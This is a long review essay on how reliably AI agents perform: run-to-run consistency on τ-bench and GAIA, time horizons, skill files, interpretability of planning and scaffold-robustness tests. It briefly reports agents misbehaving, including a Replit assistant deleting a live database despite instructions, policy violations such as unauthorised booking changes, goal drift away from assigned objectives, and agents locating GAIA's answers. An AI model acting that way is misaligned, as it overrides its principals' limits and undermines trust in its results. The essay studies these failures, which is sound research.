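Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs, with an average outcome consistency of 0.83. If its chance of success were 79.5% on every task, the expected consistency would be only about 0.48. A score of 0.83 means that the model had mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks and either succeeded or failed all five times on each of the others. GPT-5.5 therefore resembles the third agent in the table more than the first. Five runs per task can miss some unreliability, though, because a model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time.

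GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 gives it a combined score for consistency of outcomes, actions and resources of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The averages in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* imply an outcome consistency of about 0.59 on GAIA, which would mean that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly 40% to 65% of the questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed tools and rules of τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier, whereas agents on GAIA use the open web, where many more things can go wrong.

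An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so a high score is not necessarily a good sign. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 34.7% accuracy and one with 71.5% both score 0.70. Procedural consistency requires success as well as agreement between runs.

The Princeton team also compared the actions in different runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. Suppose an agent makes three edits to the invoicing program and runs the tests three times. In one run it tests after each edit, and in another it makes all the edits before testing. The two runs score 1 on the measure that ignores order, but 0.67 on the measure based on how many actions must change to turn one sequence into the other. If the company requires a test after every edit, only the first run followed the procedure.

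This pattern is partly built into the measures, because two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but not vice versa. A different order can also be harmless, for example when an agent reads the same two files in a different order before changing either.

### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

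Their conclusion depends on how they define reliability. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, and they designed it to be independent of the success rate. If a new model always succeeds at a task that the old one always failed, outcome consistency on that task stays at 1, but pass^5 rises from 0 to 100%. Someone using the agent for that task would surely call the new model more reliable.

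The team considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If two imperfect models are equally accurate, the one that fails on known tasks is easier to use safely than the one that fails at random.

The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, even if four of five runs agreed. The researchers have since corrected the formula and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a local file and on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

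### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's time horizons are a second measure of reliability, because METR estimates them at two success rates. For Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks it can handle by a factor of at least five.

If the risk of failure were constant, as in Ord's model, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours would go with an 80% horizon of just over five hours. The actual ratio is larger, at five or more. In METR's formula the ratio is 4^(1/β), so β is at most about 0.85 and success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If the same curve held for very short tasks, a company that wanted 98% success could give the model only tasks of about ten minutes or less. That is a long way to extrapolate,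 and a few faulty tasks in the suite could cause failures unrelated to length.

The gap between the two horizons does not show whether a model's results vary from run to run. An 80% success rate on three-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes the same four-fifths of them and always fails the rest, or that it has an 80% chance of completing each one. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggested that success depends more on the task than on chance, so a wide gap may be due as much to differences between tasks as to inconsistency.

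### Keeping to rules and goals within a run

An agent may have to repeat the same procedure many times in a single long run. If it has a 99% chance of running the tests after each edit, it will test after every edit in only 67% of runs with 40 edits. That percentage will be even lower if the agent becomes less likely to run the tests as the session goes on.

There is little direct evidence on whether models follow rules stated at the start of a conversation less reliably as it goes on. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check complete τ-bench conversations for violations, such as changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 93.6% of tasks, and newer models generally did better. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But these figures do not separate early violations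 from late ones. To test whether models become less reliable, researchers would have to tempt an agent to break the same rule early in some sessions and late in others.

Rabanser and colleagues also cite a 2025 incident in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The incident shows how much damage one lapse can do, but not whether the length of the session contributed.

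*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents in long runs could drift away from their assigned goal when their surroundings pushed them towards another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a stock-trading simulation, where the goal was to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. These models kept to the goal well under pressure alone. But when they were given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued in the same direction instead of returning to the original goal.

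This resembles self-conditioning, except that the errors in the context came from another model. The models may also have taken the long record of trades made for another purpose as a sign that their instructions had changed, which would be a more reasonable mistake. Either way, the result matters for systems in which one agent takes over a job from another. However, it doesn't show how often models would produce such a bad history themselves.

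Drift can also be hard to notice because agents need intermediate goals. A literature review may help a research project, but an agent that starts to treat the review as its main purpose has drifted. The agent with the invoicing program would make a similar mistake if it started aiming only to pass the tests and stopped checking whether customers' totals were right.

### Separating systematic errors from random ones

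Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error stays the same across runs and how much varies. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and they wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their method divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

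They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, running each model 30 times on the 500 software repairs in a plain ReAct loop. Suppose a fraction *q* of the runs pass a particular unit test, a small automatic check of the code. The error on that test is 1 − *q*, and it splits into

1 − *q* = (1 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. Dividing the variance by the error leaves *q*. Across many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that, if you pick a failure at random and run the model again, it will pass. The three agents in the earlier table would score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.

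The researchers also used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA on science and MMLU on general knowledge, and added the open Qwen3 models. They split the error similarly, using the probabilities assigned to each answer.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same in both groups.

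The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (random error), which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow the path reliably.

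Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. This method doesn't work for most actions. A model can't, for example, send an email 32 times and average the results.

### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, as a share of error, is little guide to how much error there is. A model that almost never fails can have very high error-incoherence if its few failures are random, whereas a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent". Under the formula for unit tests, a model that passes a test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes half the time has 0.5, even though the first is more dependable. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, replied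 that having a model whose errors were nearly all variance would be a much better position to be in. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems.

The critic also objects to the word "incoherence". Another of the researchers agreed that it had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. The measure compares separate runs, whereas long-horizon coherence concerns the steps within a single run. An agent would therefore have high error-incoherence if it followed a sensible plan to the end in every run and failed, but chose a different plan each time. It would have none if it lost track of its files in exactly the same way every time.

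A commenter on the critic's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent. This matters less for software repair, where two different solutions count as the same result if they pass the same tests.

Another weakness of the finding about length is that a model may reason longer because it is unsure, in which case uncertainty would cause both the length and the inconsistency. A long argument can also support more of the possible answers than a short one. When Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore seems to be more a sign of inconsistency than a cause of it.

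### Is the skill missing or unreliably used?

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next with the same weights. Unless the success was luck, those weights already held what the task required. Luck can plausibly explain a correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, but it is much less likely to explain a software repair that passes dozens of tests. Mixed results on such tasks are therefore good evidence that the model has the competence but does not use it reliably.

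Consistent failure points more towards a missing skill, though errors in the benchmark may also cause it. An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys. An agent that handled one of these tasks correctly could fail it every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore excluded these tasks and used only the other 26.

Rewording a request can reveal failures that repeating it does not. The Princeton team had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench, but the published averages imply that it lost about a tenth on GAIA. The average share of accuracy that each of the 15 models kept after rewording ranged from 76% to 96%. A model that always succeeds with one wording and fails with another may rely on familiar phrasing, although a poor paraphrase can also make a task harder. By contrast, most models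 coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random.

Procedural consistency means carrying out a procedure every time it is required. A model that skips the tests after nine of 40 edits clearly knows how to run them, but it has not internalised the habit of doing so. A scaffold can enforce that habit. Retries are a weaker substitute because they help only if something detects the failure and can undo it. An agent can rerun a failed test, but it may be unable to recover an incorrect refund if the customer has already spent the money.

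## Do skills and plans exist as separable parts inside the model?

When a model fails a task every time, researchers can give it a written procedure and see whether it then succeeds, which helps show what it lacked. Skill files make this test easy to run because the same model can attempt the same tasks with and without them.

### How a skill file works

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced a format in October 2025 in which a skill is a folder with a main file that begins with a name and a short description. When the agent starts, the scaffold puts the names and descriptions of all installed skills into the system prompt. If a description looks relevant to the task, the model opens that skill's main file, which may refer it to other files for special cases.

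Anthropic's example is a skill for handling PDF documents. The instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so they take up no space in the context window unless the task involves a form. The skill's folder also contains a program that extracts the fields from a form, which the model can run without reading either the program or the PDF. A skill can therefore supply facts, instructions and code that does part of the task.

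### Results with and without skill files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each combination attempted every task three times with skill files chosen by people and three times without. Contributors had to write the files independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a solution. With the files, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

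These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The reviewers discarded tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. *SkillBuffBench* also notes that in most such studies someone has already picked the right skill for the task, whereas an agent in real use has to choose from all the skills installed.

The scaffold affected how much the models gained from skill files, which contain instructions they had to find and follow. Without skill files, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in the open-source scaffold OpenHands. With them, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

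Models did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when they had skill files, by up to 7.4 points. In some cases the file prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method or replaced a better one the model would have chosen itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports larger losses from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which models did worse on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. That version averaged over seven combinations instead of 18, so one bad result affected the average more.

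Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, looked more closely at the harm. They gave three agents 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Across the 18 comparisons, there were 553 cases where an agent with skills solved a task it had failed without them, and 324 where it failed a task it had solved without them. Only three of the 18 net gains remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on the spreadsheet tasks, where success rose by 11 to 12 points. Even these gains may not carry over to new work, because the libraries were based on the agents' failures on the same benchmarks.

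Many of the 324 losses may be due to chance, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each of 110 of the 392 spreadsheet tasks, running the set twice with nothing changed would produce about 27 apparent gains and 27 apparent losses. GPT-5.4-mini's results were similar, with 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 losses per library, and it opened a skill file on at most 1% of those tasks.

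Tank and Nama interpret some of these changes as an effect of the descriptions in the system prompt, which the model sees even if it never opens a file. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated an average customs duty of about 37.7% without skills, but answered 38.757% with each of the three libraries, even though it opened no files. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have steered it towards the wrong figures. Getting the same wrong answer three times suggests that the descriptions had an effect, but there was only one run without skills, and the correct answer in that run may have been luck.

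The harm was clearer when agents did open a file. Tank and Nama examined all 81 losses on the Treasury questions and attributed 59 to files that led the agent to misread its source. One question asked for the difference in spending on public works between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 subtracted 407 from 549 and got the right answer, 142. With two skills open, it took 949 as the 1934 figure and answered 542. It subtracted correctly both times, but the instructions had led it to use the wrong number. One author assigned all these labels, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

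### What a large benefit implies

A skill file may help because the model lacks a fact, lacks a procedure, or has the procedure but fails to use it. In the invoicing job, a file might give the tax rate for a certain kind of customer, list the order in which to convert files that depend on one another, or include an instruction to run the tests after every edit. All three could raise the success rate by the same amount, but only the second would teach the model a procedure it lacked.

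Much of the benefit in *SkillsBench* seems to come from specialised knowledge. Success rose by 28.8 points on natural science tasks but by only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics, which are both covered heavily in training. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that gained most and found that the useful files included working scripts with well-chosen settings, the quirks of a data source, and the exact output format required. A capable specialist from another field would have needed these too. If a script carried out most of the task, we can learn little from the gain about whether the model lacked a procedure.

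If models fail mainly because they don't call on what they already know, writing that knowledge down first should help. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and scaffold, in which each model wrote its own skill files before attempting the task. Success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any files, while files chosen by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. This suggests that the models lacked something they could not supply themselves. But the comparison is confounded, because the models sometimes didn't find the files they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

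Tank and Nama's spreadsheet results give weak evidence for the opposite explanation. MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill on only 5% to 14% of the tasks, yet with one library it gained 62 tasks and lost 35, and it had not opened a skill in 52 of the 62 gains. If the skill descriptions caused those gains, they did so by reminding the model of things it could already do. But the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

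To separate these explanations, Tank and Nama recommend comparing runs with no skills, with skill descriptions only, and with complete skill files. Li and colleagues would add runs with irrelevant files of the same length, in case extra text alone changes results. Training with the skill files and then withdrawing them instead tests whether a model can learn to do without them.

### Do single skills recombine?

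A reusable skill should also work in combinations the model has not practised. The simplest experiments use small artificial functions in place of skills such as debugging, so researchers know exactly which combinations a model has seen.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions, such as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))), and tested them on single functions and on new chains of two to eight. Models with only supervised training got rapidly worse as the chains grew longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 43.7% on single functions and by an average of 40.3% on new chains, but made much less difference on chains the models had already seen. This suggests that the supervised models had learned particular chains, and that reinforcement learning helped them break those chains into functions they could use separately.

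Going from single functions to chains was harder, and practising single functions taught the models little about combining them. When the reinforcement learning used only single functions, accuracy on unfamiliar chains rose by 10 points to just 14.8%. This fits the Institute of Automation's finding that models trained on short crafting tasks solved almost none of the longer ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for rewarding the final result instead of training the model to match each token of a correct answer. Its tasks include commands such as "jump twice and turn left", whose parts the model has seen, but not together. Reinforcement learning improved performance on new combinations across several benchmarks.

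As with long tasks, success rates multiply, so a model that gets each function right 95% of the time should complete about 66% of chains of eight functions if combining them adds no difficulty. A much lower score means that the model has trouble combining functions it can perform individually.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses tasks about data structures to separate three possible reasons for this trouble. The chain may be longer than any the model was trained on, it may require switching between skills, or a late step may depend on a much earlier one. The invoicing job involves all three, because the model has to convert 40 files after training on fewer, move between editing and debugging, and apply in file 37 a rounding rule it found in file 3.

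There is much less evidence on agents doing realistic work. In *SkillsBench*, scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks supplied with one to three skill files, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Models may be poor at combining many written procedures, but tasks with more files may also be harder. Li and colleagues leave open whether the combined effect of several skills can be predicted from their separate effects.

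Even perfect performance on new combinations of skills would not show that each skill is a separate part of the network, because the same weights could produce all of them. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

### Reading activations and changing them

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, are temporary, unlike the weights. Researchers can record them and train a small separate program, a probe, to predict something from them. A common kind is the linear probe:

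*f*(*h*) = softmax(*W**h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and position, *W* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and the softmax function turns the result into a probability for each possible word. If the probe can predict a word the model will write eight tokens later, in texts the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about that word.

However, the model may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although writing the sequence requires no plan.

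Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the same place in the other. If the output changes to match the prompt the activations came from, that place carries information the model uses. If the output stays the same, the model either does not need the information or gets it from somewhere else.

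In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict a response's length, number of reasoning steps and final answer from the model's activations on the prompt alone. They regard this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen disagree, because predicting a property of the response does not show that the model worked towards it. For instance, hard questions tend to get long answers, so a probe might predict length just by detecting difficulty.

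### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of a plan in a model's activations comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen recount that Lindsey's team found a representation of "rabbit" that influenced the second line before the model reached the last word. When the team changed such representations, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

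Hanna and Ameisen define planning as having an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model both to produce it later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning). They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models for this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

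The largest of the five models examined internally, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when it was needed, while the smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, activations representing "accountant" were present before the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the relevant activations by five made "an" more likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same mechanisms, but these worked less reliably.

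*What's the plan?* (2026) found similar evidence of planning in the choice of article in all 23 models it tested. It added activations associated with a particular answer and checked whether the article changed too. This method can reveal a mechanism that a model does not reliably use on its own, so the result is compatible with the small Qwen3 models' failures.

Writing a rhyme requires looking further ahead than choosing an article, and the Qwen3 models did less well at it. The larger ones rhymed at least half of the couplets. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

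In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with interventions in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They looked for the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model starts the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the rhyme much better at the line break than at the next position. But when Ma and Rui patched in activations at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme in 63% of completions at the most effective layer, while patching had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

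Those two models did change their rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line. When they needed a rhyme, they apparently used information from that word instead of what was stored at the line break. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models had the same kind of plan.

The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and its confidence interval is 48% to 78%. The result also shows only that Gemma carried the rhyme sound forward. To satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition, Ma and Rui would have had to show that the patch also changed the earlier words of the line to prepare for a particular ending.

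### Several steps in a single pass

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found evidence of both conditions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*]

*J*_ℓ is the average effect, across 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the activations at position *t* on the model's final layer at the same or a later position, *t*′. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes more likely. The researchers can then swap one word's contribution to the activation for another's without changing the rest.

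When the model was about to finish a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the list included "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. This is a single example, but it clearly shows the model preparing for a chosen word.

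The method also revealed intermediate steps in reasoning. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered eight, and "spider" appeared on the list although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to six. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model worked out "spider" before "eight". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order.

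The researchers then removed the ten strongest of these word representations at each position, except for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage if the model could write out its working. Written steps can evidently replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

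Some skills did not depend on these representations. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no character count appeared on the list, and swapping the counts had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, a count did appear, and swapping it changed the answer. A well-practised habit, such as running the tests after an edit, might also leave no trace that this method can find. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear among these representations.

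### From one line of verse to hours of work

These plans are very short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break, whereas a run of the vending machine simulation could use more than 20 million tokens. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes could not predict the word eight tokens ahead any better than a guess based on word frequency, so the rhyme results are weak evidence of planning in other kinds of text. Longer plans could still exist, because a plan to convert 40 files would specify what to do rather than which words to write.

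Models are also limited in how much they can plan without writing. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of the word representations they studied were typically active at once. A model has to write to reason for longer than a single pass allows. It can also look up internal states from earlier in the context window, which might let a plan formed at the start of a task influence much later steps.

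Once compaction replaces earlier text, the model can no longer look up the internal states it computed for that text. If a goal or plan survives from the first hour of a run with compaction to the tenth, either the text preserved it or the model worked it out again from the files. The plan did not stay in the model's activations the whole time, though the model may have learned to preserve plans in text or reconstruct them very well.

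None of these interpretability studies followed a plan through hours of work. Researchers could do so by changing an agent's representation of its goal early in a job, leaving its written notes unchanged, and checking whether its decisions changed hundreds of steps later. If they did, that would be evidence of a long-lasting plan inside the model, provided the agent had not written anything about the new goal in the meantime.

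### What would count as a stored skill?

A plan for one job exists only while the model is working, but a skill must be stored in the weights to be reused. To show that the habit of running tests after an edit is a separate part of a model, researchers would have to use one set of jobs to locate a component, such as a group of attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text). They would then test that component on different jobs with different tools. Switching it off should stop the model from running tests unprompted, but the model should still edit well and run tests when asked. Switching it on should produce the habit where it was missing, including in combination with other skills.

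None of these studies found such a component for an agentic skill, though some found smaller parts with some of the same properties. Ma and Rui traced much of Gemma's rhyming effect to five attention heads, and patching only those heads at the line break changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. These heads are a small, identifiable part with a specific function, but that function is to pass along a sound, and Ma and Rui tested them only on couplets.

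Gurnee and colleagues found representations that many operations can share. When they swapped "France" for "China", the same change could alter the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. These representations hold information that a skill might use, so finding them doesn't show that skills themselves are separable.

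Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues tests something closer to a procedure. The model was given a series of past choices and had to decide whether to repeat the last one or switch. Representations of "repeat" or "switch" appeared before it answered, and swapping one for the other reversed its choice. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work on function vectors, which are activations carried by a small number of attention heads that can make a model perform a simple operation, such as giving a word's opposite. But these are all single steps, whereas debugging requires an agent to form a guess, test it and revise it repeatedly.

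A model may have no separate component for debugging, because training rewards it for succeeding and not for keeping its skills in separate places. A skill spread across the whole network would still count as internalised under the working definition if the model kept it when its scaffold, tools and setting changed. Researchers would then have no single part to examine and would have to establish the skill from the model's behaviour under those changes.

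## Which tests separate a real skill from a fragile workaround?

To show from behaviour that a model has a skill, researchers have to change something that would break a workaround but not the skill. Suppose a new model moves all 40 invoicing files to the tax library and runs the tests after every edit. It may have internalised the habit of testing, its scaffold may be prompting it to test, or it may have learned to call a tool named "run_tests" whenever a tool named "edit_file" returns. The model would score the same in its usual product in all three cases, but the changes in the table would affect its behaviour differently in each.

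| Change | A skill predicts | A workaround predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing scaffold parts, singly and together | Little loss, because the model does the missing job itself | A large loss, perhaps only when several parts go at once |
| Moving to an unfamiliar scaffold | A few early mistakes, then normal work | The same mistakes throughout the run |
| Renaming or reformatting the tools | The model reads the new descriptions and adapts | Calls to the old names, even after error messages |
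| Lengthening the task with equally hard steps | Steady accuracy per step | Falling accuracy, or collapse beyond a familiar length |
| Planting an error | The model notices and repairs it | The model builds on it |
| Deleting notes or interrupting the run | The model rebuilds its record from the files | Repeated work or forgotten requirements |
| Changing the goal midway | The model keeps what is still useful and revises the rest | It follows the old plan or starts again |

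### Removing parts of the scaffold

Developers usually switch off one scaffold component at a time, which can hide the agent's dependence on two components that do the same job. For example, a scaffold might remind the agent to run the tests and also have a reviewer that rejects untested work. The agent might complete 90% of jobs with both, 89% without the reminder and 88% without the reviewer, but only 60% without either. Researchers can test all eight combinations of three components, but ten components have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to pick those in which the parts are likely to overlap.

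Removing a component can also change how much the model has to read. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) controls for this in a study of agents that must remember to act when a later event calls for it. The scaffold links each stored intention to the evidence behind it. In one test, the researchers replaced the linked evidence with the same amount of the most recent evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 8.45 points and its rate of false alarms more than doubled, so it evidently needed the scaffold to select the relevant evidence. Discarding pending intentions at each new event lowered its score by only 1.91 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.17.

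*Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports a similar result on τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The best average score came from adding a second agent that kept a record of the run and decided when to remind the first agent of something. Showing the first agent the whole record at every step worked less well, as did giving it advice without keeping a record. Neither study shows whether the models would have kept and consulted records unprompted. To find out, researchers would have to remove the memory system but still give the model somewhere to write.

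### Moving to another scaffold

*Orchard* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for training agents, shows that a trained model can do much worse in a new scaffold. Its developers collected traces of software repairs in two scaffolds, the full-featured OpenHands and the much plainer mini-swe-agent. Models trained on these traces solved 53.5% to 57.9% of test tasks in the scaffold they were trained on, but only 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one.

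A model that fails in an unfamiliar scaffold may still be able to debug. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model trained in several scaffolds, describes more superficial causes of failure. A model may come to rely on one format for its actions, so that many more of its tool calls are unreadable in a scaffold that expects another. It may also rely on the order in which its training scaffold arranged the history. Counting unreadable calls helps researchers tell such faults from bad planning.

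Evaluators also need to compare a low score in a new scaffold with the score before training. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only in the ZeroClaw scaffold.

| Test scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 46.0% | 13.5 | 0.57 |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 14.7% | 3.3 | 0.29 |
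| Codex | 12.2% | 16.8% | 4.6 | 0.37 |

The model did far worse in OpenClaw and Codex than in ZeroClaw both before and after training, so the training did not create most of the difference. Between a quarter and a third of the gain carried over to the new scaffolds when measured in percentage points, and between half and two-thirds when measured in log-odds, which allow for the lower starting scores. The model seems to have learned a fair amount that it could use in other scaffolds.

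How unfamiliar the scaffold is to the model also matters. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests trained models in new combinations of familiar scaffold settings, and separately in outside products that the training configurations do not represent. A model could handle rearrangements of familiar parts and still fail in an unrelated product. This distinction is hard to draw for commercial models because outsiders rarely know which scaffolds a developer used in training.

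### Renaming the tools

Renaming a tool changes much less than moving to another scaffold. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed the available actions in 16 environments, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same, and the model still received a full description of each action. The paper tested models before and after training on traces that used the original names. The table shows the scores of one of these models, Qwen3-14B.

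| Environment and stage | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, before training | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld, after training | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| WebShop, before training | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop, after training | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

In the household game ALFWorld, training raised the model's score with the original names but lowered it by five to nine points with new ones, so what it learned there was fragile. The same model learned something much more portable in the simulated shop, where more than nine-tenths of a very large gain remained after the names changed.

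AgentLM-70B, an older trained agent, scored 50.2 in WebShop, but only 2.3 when the action names were replaced with synonyms and 0 when they were replaced with symbols. Some trained agents kept writing "click" after the action was renamed "press", even though repeated error messages listed the valid actions. Ignoring those messages is better evidence of a workaround than a wrong first attempt, which a capable agent might also make.

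But renaming can also hurt models that the researchers did not train. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 21.9 to about 7 in one renamed version of WebShop. OpenAI may have trained it on something similar, or the new names may have made the shop harder to use.

Gu and colleagues also offered agents the old and new names side by side and measured which they preferred. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

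IR = exp[ (1/*K*) Σₖ log((*n*_old,*k* + 1)/(*n*_new,*k* + 1)) ]

where *K* is the number of tasks and *n* counts the calls to each name in a task. An agent that uses the old name nine times and the new one once in every task scores 5, and an agent with no preference scores 1. The researchers ran each test twice with the order of the names reversed, since agents might favour whichever came first. AgentLM-70B scored 9.9 in ALFWorld but only 0.93 in WebShop, where it had failed almost completely without the old names. An agent with no preference between two names may still be unable to manage with just the new one.

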